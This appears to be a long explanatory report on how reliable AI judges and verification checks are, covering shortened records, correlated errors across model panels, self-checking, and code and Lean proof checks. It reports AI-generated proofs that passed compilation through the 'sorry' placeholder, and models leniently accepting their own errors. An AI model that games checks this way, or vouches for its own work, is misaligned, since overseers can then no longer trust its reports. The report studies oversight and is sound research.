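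The judges had reason to trust the record, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps. With a warning, three of the judges again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 went from flagging none of the 48 updated documents to flagging eight, as many as it had with no record. The warning seems to have made the judges rely on the documents again instead of weighing them against the record.

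The reply format also hid some disagreement. When Shah and colleagues let judges report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 wrong citations, but the other judges rarely or never did. An operator could send such conflicts to a person.

### Verdicts on a shortened record

Operators often shorten an agent's history before a judge reads it, because long records are expensive to process and, as RuVerBench showed, harder to judge. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how many correct verdicts are lost as a result. They showed seven models about 2,200 items from four benchmarks, each item in full and in three shortened forms. The first presents several small steps as one larger action. The second shows only the result of work that the agent handed to another agent. The third replaces the early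 part of the history with a marker.

The judges failed to repeat 31.0% of the verdicts they had got right with the full record when steps were merged, 30.9% when delegated work was hidden and 20.3% when early history was cut. In each failure, the judge gave either a wrong verdict or no usable answer. How often each happened depended on how the judge worked, as the results for merged steps show.

| How the judge works | Correct verdicts lost | Became wrong | No usable verdict |
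|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict directly | 16.4% | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| First says which evidence supports the verdict | 34.5% | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Reviews the evidence a second time | 49.3% | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The direct judge kept more correct verdicts than any other judge but also gave more wrong ones. A judge that leaves a case undecided is often more useful than one that guesses, because an operator can then supply the missing steps or ask a person. But if nobody follows up on the careful judge's undecided cases, two-fifths of the previously correct verdicts stay undecided.

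The losses probably overstate the effect of the missing evidence. Sheshanarayana and Goli counted correct verdicts that changed, but not wrong verdicts that became right, so random variation can only add to the loss. Many of the correct verdicts were also lucky guesses. On the safety benchmark ATBench, for example, balanced accuracy with the full record was mostly between 51% and 66%. In a smaller test with two of the models, tripling the missing evidence increased the loss only modestly. The models lost 17% to 24% of their correct verdicts when about a quarter of the evidence in part of each record was hidden, and 21% to 31% when three-quarters was hidden.

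### Facts left out of the output

A judge may have all the evidence and still not examine the right part of it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges the full transcript of a medical consultation and a note that an AI system might write from it. They built 500 pairs of notes, in which one note was complete and the other had a fact missing, added or altered.

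Eight versions of a simple judge scored both notes in each pair. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, it got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, with ties counted as half. When it was missing a fact, it got the lower score in only 50% to 63%. In practice, the judge would have only one note and no complete copy to compare it with. The best version that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes.

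Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. A procedure that first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note worked better. It caught 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to do both steps caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost.

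The single prompt worked only when the model could reason before answering. Without reasoning, it scored 55% on the paired test, close to chance. All eight simple judges also ran without reasoning, to imitate a cheap production check, so their results may understate what the same model could do. Even the better methods missed most omissions, especially when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients also missed most omissions, catching a quarter to a third of them, about the same share as for other errors.

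### Errors in whole scientific papers

A scientific paper contains the evidence for some of its errors, such as a table that contradicts the abstract, but not for others, such as a misquoted source. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were in mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant.

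Skepthical, which the researchers built themselves, did best on the astrophysics papers, finding 70.6% of the errors. GPT-5.5 found 61.3% with long, detailed instructions and 68.9% with a shorter version, and the second result was not significantly worse than Skepthical's. On machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the long instructions did best, at 81.1%. The choice of model mattered a lot. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

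Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on the original papers to see how many flags were false. Clearly false flags made up only 2.8% of Skepthical's flags on the astrophysics papers and 13% of GPT-5.5's on the machine learning papers. These figures make the systems look somewhat better than they are, because they leave out doubtful flags. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

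Two other studies with planted errors found similar catch rates. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, and the best system caught 71.6% of the errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught the most, 71, while making 512 comments. Nobody checked the other comments, some of which may have identified real problems already in the papers.

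Together, the systems Litvak tested found 93 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, he had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had left out unfavourable results, but no system did.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI review on 29 real errors in equations and proofs, taken from 26 mathematics and computer science papers whose authors later corrected or retracted them. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. In one case, the single call accepted a false claim for which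 the tool constructed a counterexample. The corrections and retractions were public, so some may have been in the model's training data.

| Study | Errors | Best catch rate | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 70.6% | About 97%, counting doubtful flags as right |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81.1% | About 87%, counting doubtful flags as right |
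| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | Planted | 71.6% | Not measured |
| Litvak, psychology | 100 planted | 71% | Not measured |
| Jayaram and colleagues, mathematics and computer science | 29 real | 89.7% | Not reported |

False flags matter to the people who use these tools. Most complaints about a public version of the system that Nguyen and colleagues tested were about false flags and trivial points. In surveys of authors who had used an earlier version of Google's tool, 56% at one conference and 65% at another said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Over 90% at both still found it helpful.

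### What more evidence can repair

Giving a judge the missing evidence often corrects its verdict. When Sheshanarayana and Goli restored the hidden steps, the judges recovered 85.5% of the correct verdicts they had lost when the record was shortened, and lost only 5.2% of those they had kept. The smaller test with two models suggests how much of that recovery came from the evidence rather than from asking again. Asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts. Restoring the names and order of the actions recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%. A summary that lists what an agent did, without the inputs and results, is therefore a poor substitute for the full record. An operator who shortens records can keep the originals and show the judge the relevant part when it can't decide.

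A judge's ability to detect citation errors in scientific papers depends on what it learned in training as well as on the text it is given, so fetching the cited papers helps most when its training didn't cover them. Zubeldia and colleagues estimated that general knowledge of the field was enough to detect only 4 of 45 citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 14 of 45 in machine learning. Skepthical, which always fetches the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the astrophysics citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned much of the literature.

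A judge may not use the evidence available to it. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, could also download papers in this experiment, but never fetched a cited one. If a judge needs to consult a source, the system should require it to do so. Even with the cited papers, though, Skepthical missed about half the citation errors. When a database already holds the answer, ordinary code can often do the check without a judge.

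Giving the judge more records does not help if none of them contains the decisive fact. If the customer in the refund example lied about the headphones arriving broken, the conversation, order record, refund policy and payment log would all support a refund that the shop did not owe.

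## Mistakes that the writing model and the judge share

A judge can have all the evidence it needs and still reach the same wrong conclusion as the writing model. Suppose the shop allows refunds within thirty days of purchase, but the assistant counts from delivery and approves a refund that is too late. A judge that makes the same mistake will also approve the refund, even if it has the policy and both dates.

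Judges often check an answer by working out their own and comparing the two. Suppose the generator and the judge would each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the judge also goes wrong on only 10% of the questions that the generator got wrong. If their errors are correlated, that share rises to

q + ρ(1 − q),

where q is each model's error rate and ρ is now the correlation between the two models' errors. To calculate ρ, a researcher marks each model as right (0) or wrong (1) on every question and correlates the two lists. A value of 0 means that the errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that both models fail on exactly the same questions. At ρ = 0.39, a value from one of the experiments below, the judge goes wrong on 45% of the questions that the generator got wrong.

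Even when the writing model and the judge are both wrong, the judge may notice a problem if its answer differs from the writing model's. The risk of missing an error therefore also depends on how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used public records of models' answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistakes. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions both got wrong. They used only those questions because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being correct.

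On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people answering independently would also agree more often than random choice predicts.

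Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs agreed most. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different developers agreed on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression gives about 74%. Sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points. On the second leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared developer (7) or a shared base architecture (8).

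The regression doesn't establish why models share mistakes. Models from one developer probably share training data and methods. As models improve, they stop failing on easy questions, and the questions they still get wrong may have one especially misleading option. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since two good models would both be marked wrong for choosing the same correct answer. It is hard to explain why Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, since Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

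Shared errors also distort a judge's scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models by marking shared mistakes as correct. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own developer.

If the judge that goes wrong on 45% of the generator's errors gave the same wrong answer as the generator in 60% of those cases, it would accept 27% of the generator's errors. With independent errors and random choice among three wrong options, it would accept about 3%. The 27% is only a rough illustration, because the 45% and the 60% come from different tasks.

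### How many votes a panel is worth

An operator might hope to avoid shared mistakes by asking several judges and taking a vote. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published for surveys gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as k correlated ones:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

A panel of k judges with correlated errors is equivalent to n independent judges when the average error of each group has the same variance. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average for n independent judges has variance σ²/n. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. Setting the two equal gives n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2 independent votes.

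| Number of judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 21 | 21 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Upper limit | none | 5.0 | 2.6 |

The number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. A panel of a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.39 gives fewer effective votes than five judges with a correlation of 0.20.

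In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. Each judge was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs, and the correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391 on average.

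All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the same error rates would have produced an expected 0.04 such items. All nine were right on 290 items, about ten times as many as independence predicts. On 29 of the 51 items, they all chose the same wrong label, so 9% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong. In about half of the mistakes on the 51 items, a judge labeled an item a contradiction when most people saw none.

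Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of language puzzles and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. The last column of the table shows the estimated accuracy of the same judges if they had voted independently.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
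| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

An operator would need labelled examples to know which single judge is best, but even with them could not fix the panel. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 points. Removing a judge often helped more, with accuracy rising after six of the nine possible removals, and by 1.3 points when Kohli removed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

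Kohli deliberately included many MNLI items that people disagree about. Only 179 of the 1,000 items had agreement from at least 80% of the human labellers, so the judges' reading may be reasonable on some of the 51 items that they all got "wrong". But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 clearer items and 2.0 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. Human panels are also worth fewer votes than they have members, since hard items mislead many people at once. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the MNLI items, about twice as many as the nine models.

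### A panel of 21, and a different kind of judge

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, found a similar correlation at Amazon, but their panel beat its best member. They made 21 judges by giving each of seven models three differently worded prompts. The judges read 12,726 product descriptions and decided whether each one supported a stated attribute, contradicted it or left it open. The text "Silver Finish", for example, supports the colour silver, contradicts black and leaves weight open. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their majority was right 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

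The panel's score is probably too high. An AI system wrote each description to fit an intended label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label as correct whenever the panel's majority agreed with it. This settled 88.9% of the labels without human review, so any mistake that the system and most judges shared counted as a correct answer. An expert who audited 400 of these cases found 12 errors, and a second expert found five. If those rates hold for the rest, the panel's accuracy was about 93% to 94%. The best judge's score would also fall by an unknown amount.

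Unanimous verdicts were more reliable here than in Kohli's test. The experts found no errors in the 100 audited cases on which all 21 judges agreed. When fewer than half of the judges supported the winning label, that label was right only 65% of the time. An operator could reasonably send such split votes to a person, but should first check how reliable unanimous votes are on the task.

A judge built differently from the writing model might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two "decision models", Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The paper compared them with fast, cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on about 5,000 judgments that people had also made about material such as essays and chatbot replies.

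One test used the 84 graded ratings on which Jev was most confident and wrong, 12 from each of seven datasets. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 of them (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. For Decider's most confident errors, the rate was 86.5%. If the errors had been independent, the rates would have been about 50% for Jev and 48% for Decider. Those baselines are high because they already allow for general habits such as giving low marks. On essays by learners of English, for instance, people gave one of the top two marks 36% of the time, whereas Jev and the language models did so at most 4.2% of the time.

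An operator might let a cheap decision model judge the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a language model. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, this saved money, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. But with these language models as the second stage, accuracy never rose more than 2.7 points above that of the best single judge, even when they chose the confidence cut-off after seeing the results. The language models would have repeated most of the decision model's errors on the high-confidence cases it kept.

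The two kinds of judge may be more alike than they look. Decider is adapted from the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and its training code uses an OpenAI model to label some examples. TypeSafe has not disclosed what it trained Jev on. Many of the "errors" are also open to dispute. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where those people disagreed.

### Why a low overlap can still mean shared errors

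Peng and colleagues' results on RuVerBench seem to contradict these findings. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. Peng and colleagues call this surprisingly low and conclude that failures depend more on the individual judge than on the difficulty of the requirement. However, they do not define "overlap" or calculate how much overlap chance would produce.

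The usual definition of error overlap is the number of items that both judges got wrong, divided by the number that at least one got wrong. If two judges are each wrong on a random 100 of 1,000 items, on average they will share 10 errors and at least one will be wrong on 190 items. The overlap expected by chance is therefore 10/190, or about 5%. By this definition, the overlap on RuVerBench is three to four times what chance would produce.

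If each judge is wrong on 10% of items, an overlap of 16.1% corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.20, and 20.6% to about 0.27. Three such judges would count as about two independent votes. The 10% is an estimate, because Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy instead of plain error rates, but error rates of 7% or 13% would still give correlations between about 0.17 and 0.29. If "overlap" meant the share of one judge's errors that another repeats, chance alone would give 10%, and the correlations would fall to about 0.07 and 0.12.

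These correlations are lower than Kohli's under either definition. One reason may be that the RuVerBench requirements are unusually clear. Another is that the judges err in different directions. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 was often too strict and the other two too lenient. A strict judge's wrong rejections and a lenient judge's wrong acceptances never fall on the same item, which keeps the overlap down. The overall overlap doesn't measure how often two judges accept the same bad output, which an operator needs to know to stop errors.

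### When a model checks its own work

The writing model and the judge probably share the most mistakes when they are the same model. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback often did no better, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about models given only a prompt to correct themselves, but found that correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available. Also in 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models scored their own text above other text that people considered equally good. Much newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies.

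Taking a majority vote over repeated answers from the same model removes only its random errors. Peng and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B to judge the same coding items nine times. On about four-fifths of the items, it was right more often than not, and voting made it almost always right. On the others, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time, while a majority of five was right 4.4% of the time. The model's overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

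Lu and colleagues compared judges that checked their own answers, answers from their own model family, and answers from other families. Verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy among accepted answers, was smallest for self-checking and largest across families. It shrank as the generator's and judge's answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

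Some newer models may gain little from a second check because they already check themselves while answering. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The mistakes left after such a check are likely to be ones the model has trouble recognising.

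A model might also accept its own errors because it favours everything it writes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) distinguishes this general favouritism from a specific leniency towards the model's own errors. Six models judged 1,200 answers, half of them correct, to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each answer. If general favouritism were the only cause, each model would favour its own correct and incorrect answers about equally. The researchers found that favouritism could not fully explain why the models accepted their own errors.

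Any such favouritism matters in practice because even the most capable models still produce work that falls short, and a model that favoured its own drafts would be a poor judge of whether they were ready to send. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Such tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). None of the models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

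### How much a different model family helps

The results from Amazon give the clearest estimate of what an operator gains by using a different model. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for two prompts to the same model and 0.34 for two models from different families. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of wrong outputs, and their misses are correlated as strongly as these errors were. Then 5.8% of wrong outputs would get past both judges if they were the same model with different prompts, and 4.1% would if they were models from different families. If their misses were independent, 1% would get past both.

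Accuracy improved by a similarly modest amount. One model with one prompt was right 88.0% of the time on average. Using three prompts with the same model raised this to 89.9%, and using one prompt with each of three different models raised it to 91.8%. For the same number of calls, changing the model raised accuracy by about two points more than rewording the prompt.

A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the writing model. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The test included only two same-developer pairs, and the gap was wider on RewardBench, at 0.11. But the three most strongly correlated pairs in the main test were all from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each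 of the seven developers, the panel was worth 1.9 votes, fewer than before.

An operator can measure the correlation between models' errors instead of inferring it from brand names. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 labelled items. The operator can use the same labels to measure each judge's accuracy, which matters just as much because a judge that guesses at random also makes errors that are independent of the other judges' errors.

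## Checks run as code or formal proof

Ordinary code can replace a judge that might repeat the writing model's mistakes. In the refund example, a few lines can count the days between the purchase and the request and block any refund requested after day thirty. This deterministic check always gives the same result on the same input, takes almost no compute, and counts from the purchase date even if the assistant counted from the delivery date.

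This suggests using code to settle every question that has a definite answer and leaving only the rest to a judge. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare dates to check whether the firm met the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict was material takes judgment.

| Output | What code can settle | What it leaves open |
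|---|---|---|
| A citation | The document exists, and its title and date match | Whether the document is reliable |
| A quotation | The words appear in the document | Whether the passage supports the claim |
| A refund | The request came within thirty days | Whether the policy covers this kind of damage |
| A disclosure | It went out within three business days | Whether the conflict was material |

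Passing the checks in the middle column shows only that certain faults are absent. An answer can cite a real paper, quote it word for word and still draw a conclusion that the paper contradicts. Code can also fail to produce a result, for example when a publisher's website is down. A careful operator would then treat the citation as unresolved instead of approving it.

Running the code first also makes the judge's task easier. Once the code has found the quoted passage, the judge only has to decide whether that passage supports one claim. In the RuVerBench tests, judges did best on narrow questions like this.

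### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the strongest case for checking AI output after it is generated. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The conjecture concerns the four-dimensional sphere, S⁴, which is the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre in five-dimensional space. It held that any smooth space with the same overall shape as S⁴ also matches it smoothly. The counterexample, called an exotic sphere, matches S⁴ point for point in a continuous way, but no such match is smooth in both directions.

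The proof is written in Lean, which some of the experiments on early checking also used. Each step of a Lean proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and a few permitted axioms. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the formal theorem proves that one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute a claim about all four-dimensional spheres.

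The usual objections to checking afterwards are weak here. Nobody needs to act on a theorem before the check finishes. The kernel examines every step, so an error is no more likely to go unnoticed in a long proof than in a short one. Length matters here because the proof draws on 1,075 files of OpenAI's Lean code, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026). The kernel also applies fixed rules of logic, so a false step fails even if every language model accepts it.

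The check covers only what someone has written in Lean. OpenAI's papers also state that infinitely many exotic spheres exist, but GeekRadar notes that the formal theorem does not include this claim. The lead paper also reaches its conclusion by a different method from the Lean proof. Morrison, a research mathematician who helped develop the lead paper's method, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that without a Lean proof of it, "maybe it is nonsense", and invited others to help write one.

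An operator also has to run the check properly, because a Lean file can compile without proving its main result. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets it assume a statement without proof. In its review of machine-checked mathematics, the 2026 paper *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs from one model because they relied on this placeholder. Lean's editor can show a tick mark beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on is unfinished, but a simple command lists everything the theorem assumes.

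The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. For these, it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person first creates a separate file containing the statement to be proved. The tool then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it runs several independently written kernels, which protects against a bug in one kernel but not against a bug they all share.

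### Checking that the statement is the right one

Lean can establish that a statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. A definition may differ from the usual one, or the conditions may be impossible to meet. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no even primes greater than 2.

For the exotic sphere, a mathematician can read the statement without reading the proof. Go Check Yourself traced the statement to a version of the conjecture in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. That version covers every smooth four-dimensional space that can be deformed into S⁴ in a precise sense, and the theorem is that at least one of them does not match S⁴ smoothly. Textbook versions usually also require the space to be compact, which roughly means that it has finite extent and no missing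 edges. Omitting a condition can allow an easy counterexample, but this omission is harmless because a four-dimensional space that isn't compact can't be deformed into S⁴ in the required sense. Odd definitions used only inside the proof are also harmless, since the kernel still checks that the final statement follows.

Even experts make mistakes when they translate theorems into Lean. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand. They reviewed every statement, then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements.

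In seven other cases, the models found that the published theorem lacked a necessary assumption. One theorem gives an upper limit that includes the logarithm of a number ℓ. When ℓ is 1, its logarithm is zero, so the theorem would require a positive quantity to be no greater than zero. Most of the gaps were trivial, and a specialist would probably fill them in without noticing. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 statements, has had 511 corrections of this kind, about one for every seven statements.

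Language models are therefore useful for the part of the work that the kernel can't do. In the system described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), code finds the Lean statements that might correspond to a theorem in a paper and checks whether their proofs are complete, while a language model decides whether the meanings match. That decision has all the weaknesses of a judge's verdict, but it concerns a short statement instead of a proof that may run to thousands of pages. A person can also make this decision, as in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), where an AI assistant helped write the Lean code and the human authors reviewed the statements.

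### Deciding which questions code can settle

A developer can sort ten rules by hand, but an agent in finance or medicine may face thousands of rules from regulators, each with several conditions, so developers may want a model to do the sorting. Rhodes tested this by having Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each label 832 conditions from six collections according to whether a fixed procedure could settle them or they needed judgment.

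The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with κ between 0.92 and 0.99. On 231 conditions drawn from the EU's AI Act and guidance by FINRA, an American financial regulator, κ fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. The models also erred in different directions.

| Model | Regulation: judgment questions sent to code | Regulation: code questions sent to a judge | Agent's rules: judgment questions sent to code |
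|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

Using an AI judge for a simple date comparison wastes money, but the operator can see the cost. It is more dangerous to use code for a question that requires judgment, because the system then certifies that the output complies when nobody has assessed whether it does.

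The low agreement on regulation seems to come largely from how readily each model assigns a condition to code. GPT-4o assigned 41 of the 231 conditions to code, and Llama assigned 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's. An operator could therefore get a fairly safe list by keeping only the conditions that all four models assigned to code. There were 33 of these, and code could settle 32 of them. But about four-fifths of the conditions that code could have settled would still go to a judge.

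This method worked less well on 73 conditions from the rules of an AI agent that handles credit. All four models assigned 41 of them to code, but seven of those needed judgment. One rule forbids the agent to record that a customer has consented unless the customer explicitly did so. Code could look up the consent field in the database, but the agent itself writes that field, so the lookup would only show what the agent recorded.

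More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. The models then agreed unanimously on 71 regulatory conditions that had previously divided them. Those answers were right 58% of the time, up from 49% for the earlier majority vote. A model that always answered that code could settle the question would have been right 75% of the time.

### Testing the check itself

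The models could agree and still be wrong, so Rhodes tested the checks instead of asking for more opinions. The first version of the test accepted a check if its verdicts matched a judge's on new cases. A match showed that the check could reproduce the judge's opinions, but not that the question had a definite answer.

The second version tests a check by intervention, which means changing the record and seeing what happens to the verdict. A model writes the check, and the system accepts it only if it meets four conditions:

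- It does more than pass the whole question back to a model.
- It reads fields that the agent cannot write.
- Changing the value of a field can change the verdict.
- Rewording the record without changing its meaning leaves the verdict the same.

On the credit agent's rules, this test accepted checks for 20 conditions, of which 17 (85%) were suitable for code. Choosing 20 conditions at random would have given about 13 suitable ones. All four models had agreed on assigning 41 conditions to code, and 34 of those (83%) were suitable. The test was therefore barely more accurate than the models' unanimous choices, and it accepted half as many suitable conditions. However, it rejected five of the seven conditions that all four models had wrongly assigned to code.

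The test can miss a judgment that a check depends on. One check required a model to first decide whether the agent had given advice about restructuring a debt. The model gave the same answer every time, so the check looked stable, but the answer was still a judgment. Having the model read each record five times did not help separate the two kinds of question.

The evidence about agents' own rules is thin. The 73 conditions come from one agent, and Rhodes invented the 36 records used to test the checks. Only 24 of the conditions counted as needing judgment, so the error rates in the table's last column are uncertain by more than 15 percentage points either way. For 20 of those 24, the agent's developers had specified both code and a judge. Checking such a condition with code alone would miss part of it, but that is a milder mistake than using a lookup for a condition that depends entirely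 on judgment.

For the regulations, a language model supplied the labels that Rhodes treated as correct. As a check, a person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules, and the models' agreement was similarly low, though here they all tended to choose a judge. The four main models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A small reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, sending 92% of the judgment questions in the agent's rules to code, but its result is weak evidence of what a leading model would do.

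### When models write the checks

Even if an operator knows that code can settle a question, someone has to write the code. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models could write it for 222 agent tasks, such as calling the right tools, updating a customer's account or repairing software. Each model saw the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the task, and had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. Yin and colleagues then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, of which 1,566 were valid.

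Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Tasks that involved only choosing the right tool calls were the easiest. On average, the programs accepted 79% of valid solutions for these tasks, compared with 40% for software repairs and 28% for tasks that depended on the agent's interactions or the resulting state of its environment.

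In records from nine models, programs that rejected every solution caused 88% to 96% of the rejections of valid solutions. In a separate set of runs by GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the programs rejected everything, and the other two-thirds rarely rejected valid solutions.

A small mistake in a checking program can make it reject every valid solution. For one shopping task, the program had to identify three office items in an order. Its list of keywords left out headphones, so it counted two items and rejected all nine valid solutions. For a banking task, another program's list of permitted tools omitted one that only looks up a customer's past disputes, so that program also rejected all nine valid solutions.

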